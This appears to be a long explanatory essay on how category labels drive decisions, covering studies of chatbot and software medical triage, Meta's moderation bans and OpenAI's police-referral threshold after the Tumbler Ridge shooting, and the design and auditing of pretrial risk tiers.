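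The scale contributes to errors because it has levels for "now" and "within 24–48 hours" but none for "today". Advice to see a doctor within hours fits neither level, so judges can end up recording reasonable advice as an error. The consequences depend on who uses the result. A patient who reads the whole answer sees the instruction about the emergency room, but a clinic that receives only the letter C might book an appointment for the day after tomorrow.

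The doctor on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency room immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues had strong grounds for saying he did. Three doctors had assigned the triage levels independently with very high agreement, and they cited guidelines that treat his combination of test results as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. The safety ratings come from one doctor and a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases, so they can't settle the question.

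### What the reply shows about categories

The answer categories can't fully explain why ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, because the six models had the same categories and restrictions but made different errors. With the original prompt, the six models sent the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results to the emergency room every time, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 5 of 16 versions. Another product, OpenEvidence, under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies on the same benchmark.

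The reply does not refute that figure either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they ran only one of the 16 conditions in the second study. In that condition, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, so the six models' 17 percent should be compared with 25 percent rather than 52. Four vignettes provide very little evidence.

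The 84 percent is also hard to attribute to the letter alone. The letter-only format barred any explanation, while the original asked for an explanation and a confidence score. The second study did not separately test the ban on questions or the instruction to use only the message. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the results combine changes in the advice with changes in how the judges scored it.

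Neither study gave patients a chance to reply to the model, which matters in real use. In the second study, about 60 percent of the free-text answers to patient-style messages gave advice conditional on facts the model did not have, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a test can score the model after it has asked its questions.

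In a small extension, models were told to reason like a frontline clinician and choose among four named destinations, from the emergency department to self-care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90 percent accuracy on the patient-style messages, up from 87 percent with letters alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82 to 67 percent. Because the instructions and categories changed together and each model answered each case only once, these results are at most a hint that no single set of categories suits every model.

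### When the order of the letters matters

A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence about the categories. The team gave the same 60 cases to three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points for the larger Gemma 3 12B. It also lowered accuracy by 7 points for Qwen3-8B, though that difference could be due to chance.

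They then kept the same patients and the same four actions but changed which letter stood for each action. Across all the other possible arrangements, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55 to 70 percent, close to its 72 percent with free text. In the original arrangement, it had often chosen B, a visit in the next few weeks, for patients who needed to see a doctor within two days. Reassigning the letters removed most of these errors. The other two models became slightly less accurate.

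The researchers could also use a model's internal activity while it processed the case to tell whether the patient needed emergency care. This worked almost equally well in both formats. The signal of urgency was weaker when the model chose a letter, and in Qwen3-8B it had disappeared. This suggests that the models lose some information about urgency when they convert it into a category. It does not prove that the loss causes the errors, because altering the internal activity linked to the format changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

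### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage produced the opposite pattern of errors. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented cases at four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. They tested the following models, mostly in March 2026:

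- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6
- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **xAI:** Grok-3 and Grok-4
- **Others:** DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen3-235B-A22B

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, each time by one level. They often recognized that the person was getting much worse but chose the lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence.

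All 23 of those errors came with high stated confidence, but so did 95.6 percent of all the chatbots' answers. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be about a 36 percent chance that all 23 errors came with high confidence. A hospital therefore could not rely on the confidence rating to decide which answers a clinician should check. ChatGPT Health's ratings were little better, averaging 79 percent for correct answers and 76 percent for wrong ones.

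In the other 763 errors, the chatbots rated the case as too urgent. They placed only 20 percent of the "within a week" cases correctly, and four chatbots got none of the 28 right. Clinicians also agreed with one another less often about the middle levels, so some of these errors may reflect unclear cases.

The chatbots mostly agreed about which cases were more urgent and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each chatbot that moved its lines without changing its ranking of cases. When they applied the corrections to newly written messages about the same cases, accuracy rose and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. This is good evidence that badly placed lines caused some of the errors, although nobody has tested the corrections on new cases.

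Removing the categories from the prompt made much less difference. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included the timing of any assessment, accuracy rose from 53 to 59 percent, and the share of emergencies the chatbots recognized rose from 94 to 96 percent. The chatbots therefore leaned toward urgency even without seeing the scale. Asking for the timing may also have made the answers easier to sort than the conditional advice in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

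Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, one as a contractor. Microsoft sells competing health assistants and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8 percent of answers to high-risk respiratory cases from ChatGPT-5.5, 16 percent from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 percent from Grok 4.1. Each percentage is based on 50 answers. The cases differ from the earlier ones, so comparing the results can't show whether models have improved.

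### Software in the emergency department

TriageGO, an AI tool for triage nurses, keeps the five levels but assigns patients to them differently. It estimates a patient's chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to the hospital. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission instead of the number of resources a nurse expects to use. The nurse sees the reasons for the recommendation and may reject it.

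Levin and colleagues compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system during the 180 days before and after each department adopted the tool.

| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 40% |
| 4 or 5 | 24% | 35% |

The middle level shrank mainly because nurses placed more patients in the lowest two levels, which gave those patients access to the fast track. The typical visit fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after allowing for other changes. The departments also handled almost 10 percent more visits.

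These figures support the idea that a crowded middle level slows a department down. But they measure speed and revenue, so they can't show whether the patients who moved to levels 4 and 5 belonged there. The departments adopted the tool between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was also affecting emergency care, and the comparison includes no departments without it.

The developers also have a financial interest in the results. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, two of the researchers, are entitled to royalties from the tool and work for a subsidiary of Danaher. Another Danaher subsidiary sells the tool, and Danaher funded the study.

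*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial in Istanbul that compared whole triage systems by randomly assigning 18,000 adults to the Emergency Severity Index, the five-color Manchester Triage System or Infermedica, an AI tool that uses questions about symptoms to suggest a category.

| Result | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
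|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the department were also 61 percent lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. These differences are very large for a change in triage, especially since the trial left out patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment.

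The last row of the table raises serious doubt. Boğa defines "poor risk" by vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, and says that staff applied the same definition in all three groups. Random assignment should then have produced similar shares of poor-risk patients. With 6,000 patients in each group, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 10 and 20 percent. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start or the triage system affected how staff classified them. If they were sicker, that would account for some of the extra deaths and complications.

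The paper also describes the study as both randomized and observational. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the results table gives error counts out of 6,000. Boğa rightly advises against drawing causal conclusions. Even a flawless version of this trial could not isolate the effect of the categories, because the three systems also differ in their questions and in how much they leave to the nurse.

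### How to test the levels themselves

A hospital could test the levels by keeping the same software, staff and patient information and changing only the scheme. It would randomly assign each shift to one of three arrangements:

1. Nurses use the usual five levels.
2. The software splits level 3 into a higher and a lower group, but both wait in the same queue.
3. The software makes the same split, and doctors see the higher group first.

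Comparing the first two arrangements would show what the extra label does when the official response stays the same, and comparing the last two would show what the response adds. The hospital should randomize shifts rather than patients, because patients on the same shift compete for the same doctors. It should record how long patients who later need intensive care or emergency surgery wait, how many patients get worse in the waiting room, and how much longer everyone else waits.

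A useful test would be much easier to run on chatbots. Researchers could collect one free-text answer to each case and ask doctors to sort the answers twice, once on the four-level scale and once on a scale with an added level for "today". Because the answers would be the same both times, any change in measured under-triage would come from the scale. A second experiment could make the chatbots choose from each scale, to test whether the missing level also changes their advice.

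## What happens when moderation labels decide bans and police referrals?

A moderation label can make a mistake far more harmful, or leave a dangerous case without an adequate response. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has wrongly banned people under a policy heading that covers content from non-sexual nudity to the sexual abuse of children, so a mistaken ban also labels them as suspected abusers. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but decided the conversations didn't justify calling the police. She killed eight people in February 2026. A better classifier might have spared some of Meta's users, but OpenAI's software did flag the account, and the decision that mattered in that case was how to respond to the flag.

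### From a probability to a ban

Meta's software estimates how likely a post or account is to violate a particular policy, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Depending on the result, it may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Severity, likelihood of a violation and speed of spread determine which cases reviewers see first. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 14.3 million posts other than ads in the European Union, and software made 86 percent of those removals.

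Each removal falls under a policy category, such as hateful conduct or spam. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains how violations lead to penalties. Many violations give the account a strike that expires after a year. A first strike usually brings a warning, further strikes bring restrictions, and enough strikes bring a permanent ban. But a single "egregious" violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content or a credible death threat, can bring a permanent ban at once, which the board calls "one and done".

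Users would struggle to work out when a penalty applies. One Meta page says that a 30-day restriction on posting can follow five strikes, while another says ten. Some strikes count as "severe", and McConnell, a board member, says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the board found the difference between "severe" and "egregious" unclear.

The board's first decision about banning an account concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts. Instagram has no temporary suspensions for policy violations, so the next step was a permanent ban. On June 4, 2026, the board upheld the ban but criticized the lack of intermediate penalties. It suggested long but temporary suspensions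 for some egregious cases, and periods of read-only access for people who break the rules in ordinary posts.

### One heading for very different conduct

Meta currently puts all of the following under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity:

- asking children for sex or for sexual images
- sexual blackmail of children
- content that sexualizes children
- child nudity, including drawings and AI-generated images
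- images of non-sexual child abuse, whatever the reason for sharing them

Someone who posts a video of a man beating a child in order to condemn the man therefore breaks the same policy as someone who solicits a child for sex. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company removes even non-sexual nudity because other people might misuse it. The risk of misuse is a sensible reason to take down a family photo, but not to give the parent who posted it the same label as a predator.

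Violations under the same heading don't always lead to the same penalty. Meta says it may spare an account if the person's intent was not malicious, for example if they wanted to raise awareness of abuse. The account that threatened the journalist had also violated this policy in the previous year and stayed online. Meta therefore distinguishes between these violations when it chooses a penalty, but the person who receives the notice may see only the heading.

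### The cost of a wrongful accusation

By August 2025 more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans they considered mistaken, many of them under the child exploitation policy. More than 36,000 had signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. So the problem was widespread, but these numbers don't measure how often Meta was wrong, since some of the complainants may have broken the rules.

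Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan who wants to work in juvenile justice, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta never told her which post was at fault. She wondered whether its software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

Ryan, a former teacher in London, spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and upheld the ban, so human review did not correct the error. Instagram apologized and restored his account in late July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. Two days later he got his Facebook account back, but not his Instagram account. He feared that the police would "knock on the door".

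That fear had some basis. Meta reports apparent child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that passes cases to police around the world. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million such reports in the last quarter of 2025. A banned user cannot easily find out whether one of those reports was about them.

A ban can also spread between accounts. In ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025), viewers in Los Angeles complained of losing Instagram and Facebook together. Linking accounts makes sense when a dangerous person has several, as Meta did with the man who threatened the journalist, but it also multiplies the damage from a mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such mistake, caused by hackers. They seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs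 a Juneteenth group in New York, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal agency, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. By July 2026 the petition had passed 60,000 signatures. That month a Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI tools made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10 percent more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Those claims may well be true, but neither figure measures how many mistakes the new tools make under the child exploitation heading.

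Lenient moderation rules can also cause harm. In 2022 campaigners attacked Meta for telling moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they couldn't tell someone's age (NCOSE, *Meta’s Current Policy Ignores Potential Child Abuse and Must be Changed*, 2022). Meta had adopted the rule to avoid false accusations, but the campaigners argued that it let real abuse go unreported. A narrower label, such as "possible child nudity", would ease this conflict because Meta could remove a doubtful photo quickly and save the accusation of exploitation for cases with better evidence.

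### How often appeals succeed

Meta publishes reversals by category for posts. The table uses its figures for Instagram in the EU from January to June 2025, with the percentages calculated from its counts.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Appeals | Posts restored after appeal | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% |
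| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 170,480 | 30,372 | 13,940 | 46% |
| Bullying and harassment | 851,416 | 140,573 | 28,834 | 21% |
| Violence and incitement | 795,894 | 107,074 | 19,960 | 19% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% |

Appeals under the child exploitation heading succeeded almost three times as often as appeals over hateful conduct. This suggests removals under the more damaging label were less reliable, though people may appeal more selectively when the accusation is serious. Some appeals concern posts that Meta removed before January, and Meta notes that not every restored post had been removed by mistake.

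The figures for banned accounts are less useful because Meta gives separate numbers for only two reasons, "account integrity" and fraud. Instagram closed 43.7 million EU accounts in those six months, received 11.9 million appeals and restored 4.6 million accounts. Excluding bans for those two reasons leaves about 3.3 million appeals and 1.7 million restored accounts, a success rate of 51 percent. Bans for child exploitation are probably in that remainder, but nobody outside Meta can separate them from the rest.

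Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Instagram at about 92 percent worldwide, which implies that roughly 8 in 100 actions were mistaken. A category as small as child exploitation could have a much higher error rate without visibly changing this average, since spam made up nearly half of the EU removals.

Few of these cases get outside review. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes under EU law, had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions by March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms supplied the disputed content so rarely that the centre could judge fewer than 150 of those suspensions, of which it overturned 35 percent. The centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. The Oversight Board still can't take appeals from banned users, although many of the more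 than 750 public comments on its first account case came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content.

### Flagged, banned and not reported

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary described how the company handled Jesse Van Rootselaar's account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system correctly flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

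On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible.

| | Test in June 2025 | Test described in February 2026 |
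|---|---|---|
| Danger required | Credible and imminent planning of violence | A credible risk of imminent violence |
| Missing details | OpenAI saw no planning that met the test | Reviewers may refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, means or timing |
| Hard cases | The letter mentions only human review | Mental health and behavioral experts help assess them |

The danger still has to be imminent, so the main change is how much evidence reviewers need. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. Outsiders can't check this, because the letter only summarizes the criteria and anyone who knows about the shooting will find the old conversations more alarming.

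The letter followed a meeting at which Canadian ministers had pressed OpenAI for changes. The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, no Canadian or American law had required OpenAI to report the account.

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Altman had apologized the week before for not alerting the police. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge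 shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. If so, the wording of the threshold may have mattered less than who had the final say. OpenAI asked the courts on December 7 to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

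### The gap between a ban and the police

A ban required only a policy violation, while a police referral required evidence of a planned attack. Users who met only the first threshold were banned without a referral, whether they had written one ugly message or, like Van Rootselaar, had written posts that led about a dozen employees to review them.

The ban also cut off the evidence that could have moved the case over the higher threshold. Spanish police must reassess even a woman rated low-risk within 60 or 90 days, but OpenAI could learn nothing more from an account it had closed. Van Rootselaar used another account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. She was evidently still using ChatGPT months after the ban, since OpenAI's court filing refers to her complaints about updates from the fall of 2025.

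The most promising remedy is to look for new accounts after a ban for violence and to treat the person's return as a reason for another review. In this case, the banned user had a second account. OpenAI says it already had a system for finding such accounts, while the families allege that she simply followed the company's instructions for opening a new one. The drawback is that a system that reliably recognized returning users would have to collect more information about everyone else.

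OpenAI could also recheck old cases whenever it loosens its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with outside experts "several months ago", so the new test may have existed before the shooting. If it did, applying it to accounts already banned for violence could have led to a referral in time.

Restricting an account instead of closing it would let the company keep collecting evidence and let the chatbot direct the user to help. The Tumbler Ridge case gives little reason to rely on restriction alone. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the chatbot behaved responsibly, but they also suggest that a count of refusals might have been a useful warning sign.

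The Oversight Board wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. That would help when someone moves to another service after a ban, but it would also spread mistakes. One company's false label could reach every other platform that a person in Ryan's position uses.

Van Dort proposes a tipline staffed by experts who would decide which threats to pass on to the police. This would fill the gap most directly, because a company could report a worrying case without sending an officer to someone's home.

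### What a lower threshold would cost

In this invented example, software flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of their owners will attack someone unless the police intervene. A strict rule for police referrals catches 5 of the 20 and wrongly refers 1 in 1,000 of the other owners. A looser rule catches 16 but wrongly refers 1 in 50. In a third design, experts screen the cases the looser rule selects and refer three-quarters of the future attackers and a tenth of the rest to the police.

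| Design | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Future attackers among those referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 5 | 100 | 1 in 21 |
| Looser rule | 16 | 2,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Looser rule with expert screening | 12 | 200 | About 1 in 18 |

Even the looser rule refers only 2 percent of harmless people, but they outnumber future attackers by so much that almost everyone it refers is harmless. If only 2 of the 100,000 people were future attackers, the share of referred people who are future attackers would fall to about 1 in 1,250.

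The looser rule finds 11 more attackers than the strict one but also produces 1,900 more needless referrals, or about 173 for each additional attacker. If a police visit stops only a third of attacks, that means about 520 needless referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 520 polite conversations to prevent a school shooting, but they might not accept 520 armed searches.

Expert screening looks far better, with about 14 extra needless referrals for each extra attacker found. That result depends on the assumption that experts can tell the cases apart. If they see only the conversations that the company's reviewers saw, they may make many of the same mistakes. They would probably do better if they could also check whether the person had a weapon or a history of violence, which a chatbot company usually can't do.

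### Privacy and too many reports

OpenAI has argued that an unexpected police visit can itself be dangerous, and Van Dort agrees that officers may startle someone who has broken no law and cause a confrontation. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expect it to report them, including people who would have taken its advice to get help. Novelists and frightened victims also write about violence. These objections are strong against automatic referral but weaker against review by a small group of experts who must keep what they read confidential.

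The law that Van Dort takes as a model gives companies an incentive to report too much. American companies must report child exploitation material to NCMEC once they know about it, and the largest can be fined up to $850,000 if they don't, but there is no fine for needless reports. The comparison is also imperfect because an abuse image is usually evidence of a crime already committed, while a violent conversation may not be evidence of anything.

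Platforms can also make the opposite mistake and act too late. In *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation complains that platforms often ask its fellow advocates for extensive evidence of imminent physical harm before removing a threat, and argues that such evidence often exists only after the violence. The group also reports that platforms wrongly ban journalists under child abuse labels, so its experience supports requiring less evidence to examine a threat and more to impose a permanent punishment.

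### Data that would settle the threshold

The Oversight Board asks platforms to publish how many accounts they ban under each "one and done" rule, and how many banned accounts they also report to the police, by policy. Those counts would show the size of the gap between bans and police reports, but deciding where the threshold for reporting belongs would also require knowing what happened to people on both sides of it.

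For accounts that OpenAI referred, police would need to record what they found, such as a weapon, a written plan or nothing, and whether the visit itself caused harm. They should record this at the time, because a case in which the visit prevented an attack will later look just like a false alarm.

An independent body could check later arrest records for users whom OpenAI banned but didn't refer to police, so that the company never saw anyone's criminal record. A small sample would be useless because, at the rate in the invented example, a sample of 1,000 banned users would have only about a one-in-five chance of including a future attacker. Researchers would have to follow nearly all the accounts or count more common, less serious events, such as arrests for assault or illegal weapons. Those counts would still show whether risk rises sharply somewhere below the current threshold.

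The European Union may be the easiest place for police to start recording what platforms' reports lead to, because its law already requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about suspected threats to life.

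## How should a category scheme be designed and audited?

An agency should start with the actions it can take, work out when each is worthwhile, and only then divide people into tiers. If it starts with "low", "medium" and "high" instead, it may assign a tier an action that isn't warranted for most people in it. An audit should check whether each tier's response suits the people in it, because most of them can get the wrong response even when the tier has the event rate the agency expects.

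### Designing from the responses backward

A hypothetical pretrial agency can send text reminders, require monthly check-ins or fit ankle monitors. The agency estimates how much burden each response imposes and what share of missed court dates it prevents, and counts one missed date as 100 units of harm.

| Response | Burden on each person | Missed dates prevented | Best when the chance of missing court is |
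|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 0 | 25% | Below 20% |
| Monthly check-ins | 4 | 45% | 20–60% |
| Ankle monitor | 13 | 60% | Above 60% |

The loss from each response is its burden plus the harm that happens anyway. If *p* is the chance that someone would miss court without any response, the expected loss is 75*p* for reminders, 4 + 55*p* for check-ins, and 13 + 40*p* for monitors. Reminders therefore have the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 20 percent, check-ins when it is between 20 and 60 percent, and monitors when it is above 60 percent.

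The same calculation determines how many tiers the agency needs. If check-ins prevented only 35 percent of missed dates, they would not be the best choice for anyone, and the agency would need only one line, at about 37 percent, between reminders and monitors. If check-ins worked as first assumed but monitors prevented only 50 percent, nobody would warrant a monitor. Estimates of how well each measure works are usually rough, so the agency should repeat the calculation with better and worse figures before it chooses the number of tiers.

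The full procedure has seven steps. Which steps people favor would depend on whether they support standard tiers, reporting probabilities, decision-based cut points or treating the scheme as policy.

| Step | Strongest support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the available responses | Decision-based cut points | Supporters of probabilities would leave the choice of response to the court |
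| 2. Estimate what each response costs and prevents | Decision-based cut points | Supporters of probabilities deny that an assessor has the authority to weigh these harms |
| 3. Define a category for each response that differs | Decision-based cut points | Supporters of standard tiers want the same levels everywhere, whatever each agency can do |
| 4. Derive the cut points | Decision-based cut points | Supporters of probabilities want each judge or jury to draw the line |
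| 5. Add "cannot assess" and "refer to a person" | Reporting probabilities, because uncertainty becomes visible | Supporters of standard tiers fear that reviewers will treat similar cases differently |
| 6. Choose the names | Standard tiers | Supporters of probabilities object if a name replaces the number |
| 7. Bar new responses to a label without review | Treating the scheme as policy | Review delays useful changes as well as harmful ones |

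People who treat the scheme as policy would accept the first four steps if accountable officials set the values and published them. This condition also answers much of the objection about authority. Leaving the line to each judge is harder, because judges may not have one in mind. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) describes interviews with 21 New York judges. When asked how likely a defendant's return to court should be for a judge to grant release, one replied, "I have never thought about it that way."

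Of the two extra outputs in step 5, "cannot assess" is for cases with missing facts or cases unlike any in the developer's data, and "refer to a person" is for cases that the tool can score but where the best response is unclear. *Policy Learning with Abstention* proposes finding these unclear cases by identifying all the rules that perform almost as well as the best one, then withholding a recommendation where those rules disagree. If every check-in line between 15 and 25 percent performed about equally well on the invented agency's data, the tool would refer people who score in that range. Both outputs need a default response and a deadline, or officials may simply hold people while they wait.

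For step 6, a name that describes the action, such as "monthly check-ins recommended", is harder to misunderstand than "medium risk". New York's form gives a recommendation and a number. For one sample defendant, it shows that "87 out of 100" people released with the same score return for all their court dates. In some felony cases with middling scores, the recommendation is to "consider all options". The designers put the recommendation at the bottom of the page because many judges flip through their papers from the bottom right corner.

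The new assessment recommended release for 88 percent of people, up from 35 percent under the old one. That increase is weak evidence about the effect of the wording, because the designers also changed the factors behind the score. The designers expected judges to understand frequencies better than percentages, but the format made no difference to court professionals in the pawn shop experiment. An agency should therefore test category names on its own staff.

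Step 7 matters because other officials may find new uses for a label. Suppose a jail refuses to let someone join a work program because the agency put them in the check-in tier. The agency set that tier's threshold at 20 percent for a response with a burden of 4, and nobody has calculated the right threshold for denying someone work. The written rules for each label should therefore list its permitted uses, and any new use should require a new threshold calculation.

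### What an average can hide

Suppose an auditor finds 40 events among the 200 people in a "high" tier. This 20 percent rate matches the prediction in the agency's handbook, so the tier passes a check of its average. But the tier combines 150 people with a 10 percent chance of an event and 50 people with a 50 percent chance.

The agency now wants to replace phone calls with ankle monitors for the whole tier. A needless monitor counts as 3 units of harm and a missed event as 4, so the cut point is 43 percent. The table assumes that monitors would prevent every event.

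| Who gets a monitor | Needless monitors | Missed events | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 people | 160 | 0 | 480 |
| Only the 50 at higher risk | 25 | 15 | 135 |
| Nobody | 0 | 40 | 160 |

Monitoring everyone does three times as much harm as monitoring nobody. An auditor who compared the 20 percent average with the 43 percent line would notice the problem, but might conclude that nobody in the tier needs a monitor. To find the 50 people who might need one, the auditor would have to look at the scores inside the tier.

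Even then, the numbers are small. With 15 events among 150 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 16 percent, well below the line. With 25 events among 50 people, the range is 37 to 63 percent, which includes the line. The audit would give the agency strong grounds for sparing the 150, but only moderate grounds for monitoring the 50. The auditor should also decide how to split the tier before looking at the outcomes, because trying enough splits will turn up a group that looks dangerous by chance.

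### Seven tests and the records they need

| Test | Records it needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by tier | Events over a fixed period, and the response each person received | Rates differ from those the scheme assumes |
| Spread of risk within a tier | The original scores as well as the labels | Many people are on the wrong side of the response's cut point |
| Jumps in treatment at cut points | Scores, labels and final decisions near each line | Treatment changes sharply but later events do not |
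| Overrides by direction and group | Each recommendation, decision and reason, with the person's group | Staff reject lenient advice more than harsh advice, or do so more for one group |
| Outputs never issued | A monthly count of every possible output | An output disappears |
| Harm from the response itself | Days in jail, lost jobs and lost housing, for people with and without the response | The response does damage without preventing events |
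| Log of versions | The date, author and reason for every change, with a copy of the old version | Results change on a date that nobody can explain |

The test for missing outputs is the easiest to run. If a tool usually recommends release in 5 percent of cases, the chance that it would recommend release in none of 200 cases is about 1 in 30,000. A monthly count would have shown almost immediately that ICE had removed "release" as an output.

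An audit should break overrides down by type of case. According to ideas42, New York's new assessment recommended release for about 84 percent of both Black and white defendants in its first months. Among people with that recommendation, judges released 69 percent of Black defendants and 72 percent of white defendants without conditions. That gap was about 3 points, while the gap in violent felony cases from 2021 to 2023 was 17 points. The gap may have grown between the two periods, but an auditor who looked only at the overall rate could easily miss a large gap in one type of case.

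Harm from the response is the hardest thing to measure. The best evidence again comes from comparing people on either side of a cut point. If people just above the cut point lose their jobs more often than those just below it but commit no fewer offenses, the agency has good reason to reconsider the response.

### COMPAS with two definitions of "high risk"

An auditor who merges tiers also chooses a cut point. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 investigation, compared COMPAS labels with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Its best-known result counts both "medium" and "high" as predictions that someone would reoffend. Under that definition, the false-positive rate is the share of people labeled medium or high among those who did not reoffend within two years.

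ProPublica also tried counting only the "high" label.

| Labels that count as a prediction of reoffending | False positives, Black defendants | False positives, white defendants | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 45% | 23% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| High only | 16% | 5% | 11 points | About 3 |

The narrower definition cuts the gap in percentage points by about half but increases the ratio. About two-thirds of the Black defendants in the 45 percent and four-fifths of the white defendants in the 23 percent had only a "medium" label.

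Moving the line also affects the opposite error, missed reoffending. With medium and high merged, 28 percent of Black defendants who reoffended had a "low" label, compared with 48 percent of white defendants who reoffended. If only "high" counts, defendants labeled "medium" also fall below the line, so both rates must be at least as high, though ProPublica doesn't report them.

ProPublica merged the medium and high tiers because, according to the developer's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. That is reasonable for studying supervision, but the second row of the table would be more relevant to a judge who detains only people labeled "high". The error rates are based on labels rather than judges' decisions, so they can't show how many people spent extra time in jail.

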